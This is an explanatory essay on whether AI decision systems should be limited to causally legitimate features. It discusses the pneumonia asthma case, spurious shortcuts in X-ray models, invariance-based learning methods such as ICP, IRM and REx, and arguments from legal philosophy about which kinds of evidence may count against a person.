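# Should AI systems be limited to causally legitimate grounds for their decisions?

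## Four meanings of a legitimate ground for a decision

Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices base many of their decisions about people on predictive models. These programs search records of past cases for the combination of features that best forecasts an outcome, such as a death, a missed court date or an unpaid loan. They will use any feature that improves the forecast, including features that nobody would offer as a reason for a decision. People working in machine learning, medicine, law and philosophy disagree about whether designers should exclude any of these features and, if so, which ones.

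*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Another system was less accurate but produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia.

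Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule looked wrong. But it fitted the data, because asthmatics in the records had died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked the doctors about it, the doctors said most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care, and that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care as fact, but neither account includes a measurement of it.

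If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have sent asthmatics home and withdrawn the care that had made them low-risk. Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the old care too. The team could easily have fixed the asthma problem by, say, dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatics, but it decided against using the neural networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 patients from the same project, they found the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original team had missed.

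A "causally legitimate ground" is a feature that a decision may rest on because of how it is causally related to the outcome, but the phrase covers several ideas that need separate treatment. People who call a feature a legitimate ground may mean that it influences the outcome; that its relation to the outcome is the same in every setting considered; that law, ethics or the purpose of the decision permits its use; or that experts in the field accept it as a reason. Asthma was disqualified as a ground even though it meets three of these four conditions. It affects the risk of death, no rule forbids a doctor to consider it, and doctors do consider it, although they count it in the opposite direction from the model. It fails only the condition of sameness across settings, and only because using the model as planned would have changed the setting.

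### Causes, effects and confounders

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to each variable it directly influences. With only two variables, the important distinction is whether the model predicts from the cause or from the effect.

`age → death from pneumonia`

`pneumonia → fever`

Age is a *causal feature* for predicting death because it influences the outcome, while fever is an *anticausal feature* for predicting pneumonia because the outcome influences it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that machine learning constantly predicts causes from effects. For example, a person who means to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a program that reads handwriting infers the intention from the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) also recalls the discovery that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more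 often than the reverse. A rule of "causes only", taken literally, would therefore outlaw handwriting recognition and most of medical diagnosis.

Two variables can also move together when neither influences the other.

`marker on the X-ray ← hospital → pneumonia`

Hospitals differ in the markers they put on X-rays and in how many of their patients have pneumonia. If the records leave out the hospital, it is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both the feature (the marker) and the outcome (pneumonia). The marker will then predict pneumonia even though it has nothing to do with the lungs.

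Selection produces a similar illusion by another route.

`appendicitis → admission to hospital ← pneumonia`

Appendicitis and pneumonia are each enough to get a patient admitted to hospital. Admitted patients without appendicitis must be there for another reason, such as pneumonia, so the two diseases will look negatively related in hospital records even if they are unrelated in the population. A model trained only on those records will learn the relation as if it were real.

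An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and deletes the arrows pointing into it in the graph. According to the doctors, asthma affected the risk of death in two ways.

`asthma → death` and `asthma → intensive care → death`

If every low-scoring patient is treated at home, none of them receives intensive care. This removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care for those patients, and with it the entire protective effect, leaving only the direct arrow, which raises the risk.

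### Predicting an outcome and choosing an intervention

Not every decision needs a graph. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker in a drought, who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, with another who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. For the umbrella a forecast is enough. They write the payoff as π, the decision as X₀ and the outcome as Y, and split the value of changing the decision into two parts:

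$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term $\partial\pi/\partial X_0$ is the value of the decision given the outcome, so evaluating it requires a prediction of Y. Estimating the factor $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, the effect of the decision on the outcome, requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on rain, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ is zero and any feature that improves the forecast can be used, whether or not it is causal.

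Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, a painful operation that makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Much of the decision to operate therefore depends on predicting who will die within the year. But they left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, and including those deaths would have mixed a causal question into a predictive one.

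Pneumonia triage is not an umbrella problem, because admission changes the chance of death. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the notation for what went wrong. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) their outcome without it. A model trained on pooled records estimates $E[Y\mid X]$, the average outcome for people with features X under whatever treatment they received. Triage requires $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, the risk if untreated, or better still $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]$, the difference treatment makes.

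An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 20 in 100 asthmatics would die at home and 5 in 100 in intensive care, while 10 in 100 other patients would die at home and 8 in 100 on an ordinary ward. If the hospital has always sent all asthmatics to intensive care and all other patients to an ordinary ward, its records show death rates of 5 percent and 8 percent, and a model trained on them will rank the asthmatics as safer. Yet admission saves 15 lives per 100 asthmatics and only 2 per 100 other patients.

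More records of the same kind would not help. Liu and colleagues list *overlap* as a requirement for estimating a treatment's effect, meaning that among people with the same features, some must have received the treatment and some not. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, the records contain nothing about asthmatics at home. The estimate also requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but doctors often act on impressions they don't record.

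A related weakness of pooled risk scores is that they become outdated when treatment changes. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "zombie predictions" for criminal justice scores that still reflect the years before a bail reform and so overestimate the risk defendants now pose.

The asthma rule is still true as a prediction. Caruana remarks that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the rule in its model, because it expects asthmatics to keep receiving the same treatment. The insurer can make that forecast without knowing what causes the pattern, but a hospital using the same data and model for triage needs to know the cause.

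### Environments and ordinary training

The scanner marker problem also occurs in practice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studies 158,323 chest X-rays from three *environments*, meaning separate sources or settings of data, such as hospitals, states or years. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from a network in Indiana. A neural network trained on the New York and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana images were *out of distribution* for this network because of a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it was used on.

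Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it selects the model f with the smallest average error over all n training examples:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the true answer is yᵢ. The formula pools everything and makes no mention of which hospital an example came from. (Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, is a later method that does use this information.) Knowing the hospital was worth a great deal here. A trivial rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled data.

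Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9 percent of the New York and NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture. They did not show that the pneumonia network used the token. Their better evidence that it used the hospital comes from an experiment in which they changed only the gap in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

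A feature like the token is called *spurious* because it predicts the outcome in the training data through a relation that can vanish or reverse elsewhere. A decision rule that a model builds on such a feature is a *shortcut*. Models newer than the networks of 2018 still use shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add a single disease to clear chest X-rays, and every interpretation model they tested also changed its estimates for the other diseases. Some of these changes may be correct, because the editor often enlarged the heart when prompted to add something else, but adding fluid to the lungs should hardly alter the estimate for a hernia.

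*Invariance* is the opposite property, a relation between features and outcome that is the same in every environment considered. It does not coincide with causation or with usefulness. Take a symptom that appears in 90 percent of people with pneumonia and 10 percent of people without it, in every hospital. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{symptom})=\frac{P(\text{symptom}\mid\text{disease})\,P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{symptom})}$$

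so at Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia a patient with the symptom has the disease with a probability of about 82 percent, and at the NIH's rate about 10 percent. The disease produces the symptom in the same way in both places, yet the inference back to the disease changes. Chest tubes show the reverse. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube on an X-ray may well predict a collapsed lung in any hospital. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on tubes could still miss the patients who matter most in an emergency department, the ones nobody has treated yet.

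### Admissible grounds and accepted reasons

A feature can be causal and stable but still inadmissible. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that British law on direct discrimination forbids treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, even if there is a true difference in risk, ability or merit. Insurers could use sex in their risk assessments until 2012, when a ruling of the European Court of Justice ended the practice. Law and ethics do not always agree on what is admissible. Many people would think it unfair for a lender to reject applicants for owning an Android phone, but Sargeant and Magnusson judge that this would not break British discrimination law, because spending habits and income are not protected characteristics.

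The purpose of a decision sets limits too. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* imagines a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach may be perfectly consistent, and the choice is still arbitrary, because sneaker colour does nothing to win races. (The chapter mostly uses "legitimate" for a broader matter, whether an institution should automate a decision at all.)

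Expert acceptance is the loosest of the four meanings, and writers often blend it with another. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applies its title phrase to a model only if the model's implicit rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". A rule that relies on the chest tube could meet the first condition and fail the second.

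The table compares the four meanings. Several of its entries are debatable, especially those on sex and postcodes.

| Feature and decision | Causes the outcome? | Same relation everywhere? | Admissible? | Accepted by experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, in diagnosis | No, the disease causes it | In part; its weight as evidence varies with how common the disease is | Yes | Yes |
| Sex, in motor insurance | Disputed | Not if driving habits change | Contested; barred in Europe since 2012 | Insurers long relied on it |
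| Scanner marker, in reading an X-ray | No | No | No, it is irrelevant to the purpose | No |
| Postcode, in flood insurance | Yes, location exposes a house to water | While rivers and flood defences stay as they are | Usually | Yes |
| Postcode, in university admission | At most indirectly, through schooling and income | Doubtful | Contested | Contested |

The two postcode rows concern the same piece of data. A postcode gives a flood insurer an almost direct measure of the risk, but in university admissions it is a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for others, such as family income or race. An applicant can reasonably object to being marked down for their postcode.

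### The question and the positions

The question is whether designers, regulators or courts should confine AI systems to grounds that are legitimate in one or more of these senses, or let the systems use any information that improves prediction. Some machine learning researchers would restrict models to causal or invariant features so that they stay reliable when conditions change. Many lawyers and philosophers would bar certain features from counting against a person, however predictive those features are. In medicine, a common demand is that a model's reasons match those that specialists accept. Opponents of restriction would let models use all predictive information and would regulate the results. Others take a middle position and would reduce the weight given to an unstable or biased feature instead of banning it.

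## The case from robustness: causes stay predictive when conditions change

Some statisticians and machine learning researchers want models confined to causes because they expect such models to keep working when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen argue in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever anyone does to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with the process that produces the outcome from those causes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo recognized this in the 1940s, as Bühlmann recalls in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), but using it to choose a model's features is more recent.

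### An example with two features

Suppose a feature X₁ influences the outcome Y, and Y influences a second feature X₂:

$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

X₁ and the two noise terms, N₁ and N₂, are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version of this example.

A model that may use only X₁ does best by predicting X₁ itself. Its error is N₁, so its mean squared error is 1. A model that uses both features does better, because X₂ contains information about N₁. Its best prediction is the average (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has an error of (N₁ − N₂)/2 and a mean squared error of 0.5.

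Suppose both models are used where the second relation has reversed, so that X₂ = −Y + N₂. The two-feature model misses by X₁ + 1.5N₁ − 0.5N₂, and its error rises to 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The model that uses X₁ alone still has an error of 1.

If a reversal happens in a fraction p of cases, the two-feature model's average error is

$$0.5(1-p) + 3.5p = 0.5 + 3p$$

which exceeds 1 only if p is more than one in six. On average error, then, the restriction pays only if reversals are fairly common. On worst-case error it pays however rare they are, since the comparison is 3.5 against 1. Reversal isn't even the worst that can happen. If someone fixes X₂ at 100, the two-feature model's error is about 2,500.

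The one-in-six threshold applies to a model trained on data with no reversals. If one in six of the training cases had been reversed, ordinary training would have cut the weight on X₂ from 0.5 to about 0.26, and the average error would have been 0.83, still better than with X₁ alone. So the average-error argument for the restriction works only if reversals are more common in future cases than in the training data. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a related result for a similar model in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. If the strength of the link from Y to X₂ varies randomly around zero from one setting to the next, a model trained on the pooled data does no better on average than the causal model, and usually does worse. If the link varies around some other value, the causal model is sure to do better on average only when the variation is large enough.

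### Why no other predictor has a better worst case

The general result concerns the largest error a predictor can have in any environment. Write R^e(f) for the mean squared error of predictor f in environment e, and let f_PA be the predictor that gives the average value of Y for each setting of Y's direct causes (its "parents" in the causal graph). Let 𝓔 contain every environment that someone could create by intervening on the features, and let W(f) be the worst error of f, meaning the largest value that R^e(f) takes in 𝓔, or the limit if there is no largest. Then for every predictor f, whatever features it uses,

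$$W(f_{PA})\le W(f)$$

Statisticians call f_PA *minimax*, because it minimizes the maximum error.

To prove this, take any environment e. The set 𝓔 also contains an environment e′ in which the causes have the same distribution as in e but all the other features are random numbers. Those features carry no information about Y in e′, so no predictor has a smaller error there than f_PA. Since f_PA does not use those features, its error is the same in e′ as in e. The error of f in e′ is therefore at least as large as the error of f_PA in e. This holds for every e, so the worst-case error of f is at least as large as that of f_PA.

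Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove the inequality for any set of features whose relation to Y is invariant, where 𝓔 contains all distributions that preserve that relation. The direct causes of Y are the standard example.

### What the result assumes

This result depends on several conditions, each of which can fail. Bühlmann requires that the changes a model may face neither act directly on Y nor alter the mechanism that connects the features to Y. The simplest version of the result also requires the data to include all of Y's direct causes, and the proof above allows interventions to be arbitrarily strong.

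The pneumonia model had no feature for intensive care, which affects the risk of death, so the relation between asthma and death would change if a hospital changed who received that care. Peters and colleagues warn that invariance can fail in this way when a set of predictors leaves out a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one.

Hidden confounders can also make a model fail when conditions change. Suppose an unrecorded variable H raises both X₁ and Y, with X₁ = H + N and Y = X₁ + H + N₁, where H, N and N₁ are independent and each have variance 1. In the records, Y rises by 1.5 for each unit of X₁, because a high X₁ is also a sign of a high H. If someone sets X₁ from outside, Y rises by only 1. A model with the coefficient 1.5 has a mean squared error of 1.5 on the records, but its error grows without limit as interventions get stronger. A model with the coefficient 1 has an error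 of 2 in both situations. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues extend the minimax result to cases like this. The causal function, here the coefficient of 1, is still the minimax choice, but the analyst can't obtain it by regressing Y on its causes. Learning it requires something extra, such as an outside variable that shifts X₁ and has no connection with H.

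The requirement that changes in conditions must not act on the outcome, Y, excludes much of medical diagnosis. For example, the share of X-rays showing pneumonia was about thirty times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, which is a difference in the outcome itself. An X-ray also shows the effects of pneumonia, not its causes. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that whether an image is a cause or an effect depends on what the model predicts. If the model predicts the label a human annotator gives the image, the image is a cause of the label, but if it predicts the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the image is an effect of the disease.

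No one can verify from the training data that the mechanism will stay the same in a new setting. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe that no nontrivial guarantee about an unseen setting is possible without an assumption of this type. That seems right, and defenders of ordinary training also rely on an assumption, namely that nothing will change.

The strength of the interventions matters as well. Let X₂ = kY + N₂, where k was 1 in training. The two-feature model's error is then

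$$\tfrac14\left[(1-k)^2+(2-k)^2+1\right]$$

which stays below 1 as long as k is between about 0.38 and 2.62. The link between Y and X₂ could lose half its strength and the two-feature model would still win, by 0.875 to 1. If X₂ became pure noise (k = 0), it would lose with an error of 1.5. Someone who is confident that k will stay near 1 therefore has no worst-case reason to drop X₂. Christiansen and colleagues accept the point, noting that for linear models and limited interventions other predictors have a smaller worst-case error than the causal one.

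### Stable features that are not causes

The worst-case argument is strongest when people have a motive to manipulate the features a model uses. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that prices car policies by the number of safety features and the colour of the car, both of which correlate with claims. Installing safety features lowers both the quote and the risk, while choosing a colour with a good claims record lowers only the quote. If the insurer's model uses only causes of claims, drivers can get a better price only by changing something that affects claims.

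But the same paper shows that "causes only" is stricter than robustness requires. Add to the two-feature example a third feature, X₃ = Y + N₃, which nobody can tamper with. It is an effect of Y, but the prediction (X₁ + X₃)/2 has an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of X₁ alone. Kühne and colleagues use a set called the *stable blanket*. It contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that can't be manipulated and aren't downstream of an effect that can be, and the other causes of those direct effects. They prove that a predictor built on this set never has a larger error than one built on the causes alone, in any of the environments considered.

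They also tested the idea on a physical device, a tunnel fitted with a lamp and light sensors. The models had to predict a yes-or-no outcome derived from one sensor while an opponent altered readings at another position to lower the average prediction. The opponent succeeded only against the model that used every variable, and that model also had the largest error when the opponent had the widest choice of alterations. The best model used the lamp settings, along with readings that do not cause the outcome but came from a position the opponent could not alter.

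Even requiring invariance can be too strict, because it can exclude a feature that is informative under every condition but whose relation to the outcome changes. In one counterexample, the outcome Y is a coin toss, and a feature copies it perfectly under some conditions and with occasional mistakes under others. Outsiders can influence which conditions hold, so the stable blanket is empty, and a model limited to it must always predict one half, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time under the conditions where mistakes occur, a model that uses it can keep its mean squared error at or below 0.09 under all conditions.

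So the argument from robustness supports requiring AI systems to use features that stay predictive under the changes one expects. It supports limiting them to causal features only where the other features are open to large, unpredictable change.

### Finding the causes from several environments

A designer usually doesn't know which features are the causes. *Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, searches for them by comparing environments. The analyst fits a regression on each subset of the features and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. The analyst then discards the subsets that fail the test and reports the features that belong to all the remaining ones.

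Take the two-feature example again, with a second environment in which X₁ has a variance of 4 and the link to X₂ has reversed.

- The empty subset fails, because the variance of Y is 2 in one environment and 5 in the other.
- X₂ alone fails, because its coefficient is 2/3 in one and −5/6 in the other.
- The pair fails, because the weight on X₂ changes sign.
- X₁ alone survives, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both.

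The method therefore reports X₁. If the second environment had changed only X₂, the empty subset would have survived too, because Y would have had the same distribution in both environments. The empty subset contains no features, so the method would have reported none.

That caution is what makes a guarantee possible. If S* is the true set of direct causes, Ŝ the reported set and α the test's rate of false rejections,

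$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With α at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every reported feature is a cause, because S* survives with at least that probability, and when it does, no feature outside it can belong to every surviving subset. The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so the method may miss causes. Its main version also assumes that no hidden confounder affects Y.

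Invariant causal prediction is often too cautious when the goal is prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run similar tests but keep the subset of features that passes and predicts best on held-out data. If all the environments are identical, their method uses every feature, while invariant causal prediction uses none. Both methods search over subsets, and 20 features already make more than a million. Neither works on images, because no single pixel causes anything of interest.

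### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) for data such as images, where a model has to construct its own features. Their motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because most of the cows in its training pictures are in green pasture. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's pictures are in pasture and 90 percent in another's, the difference is evidence that the background is not part of what makes something a cow. Ordinary training loses this evidence because it pools the pictures.

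IRM keeps the environments apart and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\ \ \text{with}\ \ R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } v \text{ and every } e$$

Here 𝓔_tr is the set of training environments, and R^e is the model's average loss in environment e. The representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and the classifier w turns those features into a prediction, so w∘Φ is the complete model. The letter v stands for any classifier that might replace w. The designer wants the lowest total loss among models whose classifier could not be improved in any single environment by refitting it there. A representation that includes the background tends to fail this condition, because the best weight to put on green differs between the two countries.

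Solving this exactly is hard, since every constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Φ is now the whole model, and w is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If this rate is zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. If it is far from zero, the model is badly calibrated there. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary training with each environment counted equally.

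For squared error, the gradient is −2E[(Y − Φ)Φ]. In the two-feature example, the model Φ = X₁ has a gradient of zero both before and after the reversal, so its penalty is zero. The model (X₁ + X₂)/2 has a gradient of zero in the original environment but 2 in the reversed one, which gives a penalty of 4λ. (The best multiplier in the reversed environment would be −1, which would flip the sign of every prediction.) With a large enough λ, X₁ has the lower training loss.

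Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They could not prove this for nonlinear models such as neural networks, and researchers still disagree about whether their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), works reliably in practice.

### Colored MNIST

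Their main demonstration, in 2019, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75 percent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, with exceptions in 20 percent of cases in one training environment and 10 percent in the other, so colour was a better guide than shape in training. In the test environment, 90 percent of the images were exceptions, which reversed the relation between colour and label.

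| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary model relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours reversed. In that test, IRM came within about 6 points of a model trained without colour, although the only sign that colour was unreliable was that it matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training set and 90 percent in the other. IRM was 16.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model in the training conditions and 49.8 points more accurate in the reversed ones, so its average accuracy would be higher if reversal happened more than one time in four.

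The experiment shows that the method can work under conditions arranged to suit it, with one shortcut, a known division into environments and a complete reversal at the end. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, repeated the design with text, training a single layer on top of a frozen language model. When the shortcut reversed, IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine of their set-ups. When it did not, IRM lost by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The researchers had planted or deliberately strengthened these shortcuts too.

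### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler test of stability. IRM asks for one classifier that is optimal in every environment, whereas *risk extrapolation* (REx) asks for a model whose average loss is equal in every environment. Its more practical form, V-REx, minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

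where θ stands for the model's parameters, m is the number of training environments and β sets the weight on equality. In the two-feature example, X₁ alone has losses of 1 and 1, with a variance of zero. The average of both features has losses of 0.5 and 3.5, with a variance of 2.25.

Risk extrapolation (REx) gets its name from another form of the method, which minimizes the worst weighted combination of the losses and allows some weights to be negative. With two environments, the weights might be 2 on the worse and −1 on the better. This approximates the loss in an imaginary environment as far beyond the worse one as the worse one is from the better. An older method, group distributionally robust optimization, uses only positive weights, so it doesn't protect against environments more extreme than those in the data. As a side effect, REx may raise the loss in the easiest environment to bring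 it level with the others.

The two methods have different weaknesses. If the mix of inputs changes, say from mostly young patients to mostly old ones, but the relation between inputs and outcome doesn't, IRM has no advantage over ordinary training. REx can still help by improving the model on the inputs it handles worst. REx is at a disadvantage when environments differ only in how noisy they are. Suppose N₁ has a variance of 1 in one hospital and 2 in another. The model that uses X₁ alone correctly applies the same rule in both, and its IRM penalty is zero, but its losses are 1 and 2, so V-REx penalizes it for noise that no model could remove.

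On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7 percent accuracy in the test environment, slightly above IRM. However, the paper marks some of these results as coming from settings tuned on the test environment, which a designer could not do for unknown future conditions. The paper also reports results on the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a benchmark suite, with settings chosen using only data from the training environments. There, ordinary training scored 52.0 percent, IRM 51.8 and V-REx 52.1.

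## The case from fairness: some features may not count against a person

Many lawyers and philosophers would exclude some features even when their link to the outcome never changes and robustness gives no reason to drop them. They think a decision about a person should rest on what that person did or could control, and on facts connected with the matter at hand. On this view, a model that refuses people loans because of the district they grew up in would wrong them even if it were accurate in every city and every year.

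### Evidence about this case

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road late at night. She cannot see its colour. The town has two taxi companies, and Red Cab ran 60% of the cabs on the road that night, so the probability that one of its cabs caused the crash is 0.6. A civil claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more probable than not, but most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay on this evidence.

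The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson both want a third man dead and independently fire at him, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice fired it is 0.95, yet convicting Tice of murder on that basis seems wrong.

Thomson suspects that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the crash. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. The share of red cabs in town has no such connection to this crash.

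This requirement is much looser than "causes only", because it also allows evidence that is an effect of the disputed fact or shares a cause with it. It can also allow statistics. Thomson considers a rejected job applicant who shows that the racial makeup of an organization's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so the figures meet the requirement.

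Thomson's argument for causally connected evidence is about luck rather than accuracy, and she concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. A jury that convicts Tice by counting pellets has good reason to think him guilty, but if he is, the jury is right only by luck, like someone who says a lottery ticket will lose because most tickets do. Causally connected evidence, if it is what it seems, guarantees the conclusion. Thomson sympathizes with the view that imposing liability without such a guarantee is unjust, but she does not claim to have proved it.

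The requirement can make courts less accurate. In 100 crashes like Mrs Smith's, a court that always made Red Cab pay would be wrong about 40 times, while a court that never did so would turn away about 60 people whom Red Cab had injured. If only accuracy mattered, Red Cab should pay. But it would then pay for all 100 crashes and its competitor for none, however carefully Red Cab's drivers drove.

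Thomson's argument concerns past events that left traces. A risk score concerns a possible future event, which has no effects to observe yet, and hardly anything about a person guarantees that it will happen. Applied strictly to forecasts, the argument would forbid penalizing anyone for a predicted act, whatever features the model used. People who want to allow some predictions and bar others need a different principle.

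### Treating people as individuals

Every prediction about a person relies on what happened to others, which is a problem for the common proposal that decision makers should treat people as individuals. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a highly skilled driver who objects to paying the usual insurance rate for a red sports car. The insurer could install a device that records how this person drives, but to predict anything from the recordings, it would have to compare them with other drivers' recordings and accidents.

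Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts this and bases the requirement on respect for autonomy. On this account, a decision maker should give reasonable weight to available evidence of how a person has used their freedom to choose, and should not treat their future choices as settled by the group they belong to. Generalizing is compatible with both demands. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson even holds that an inference from someone's race need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require such an inference.

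Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, gives a stricter account for policing, bail and sentencing. On this account, a law is fair to people only if they can see what it requires and act to avoid its penalties. A feature may therefore raise someone's risk score only if that person can deliberately control it and the public knows that the authorities use it. Any burden that people can't avoid must also be outweighed by benefits to those same people, and lower crime for everyone else does not count.

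These conditions differ from a requirement that features be causes. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that risk tools raise offenders' scores for financial stress, parental neglect, experiences of domestic violence and the crimes of friends or family. Some of these may well contribute to crime, so a rule that allowed only causes could admit them. Jorgensen would bar an unstable family background because nobody chooses it, but would let a large purchase of ammonium nitrate fertilizer count. By this standard, most current uses of prediction in bail and street crime are unacceptable, although some uses against white-collar crime might pass. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, makes the related complaint that risk tools turn an autonomous person into a predicted object.

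People may manipulate the features if they are published. Jorgensen replies that this matters only if a feature is loosely tied to the outcome and people can easily change it without changing the outcome. Students who practise for the law school admission test, for example, also get better at the reasoning that law schools want. On this point, fairness and robustness are both reasons to choose features that a person can't change without also changing the outcome.

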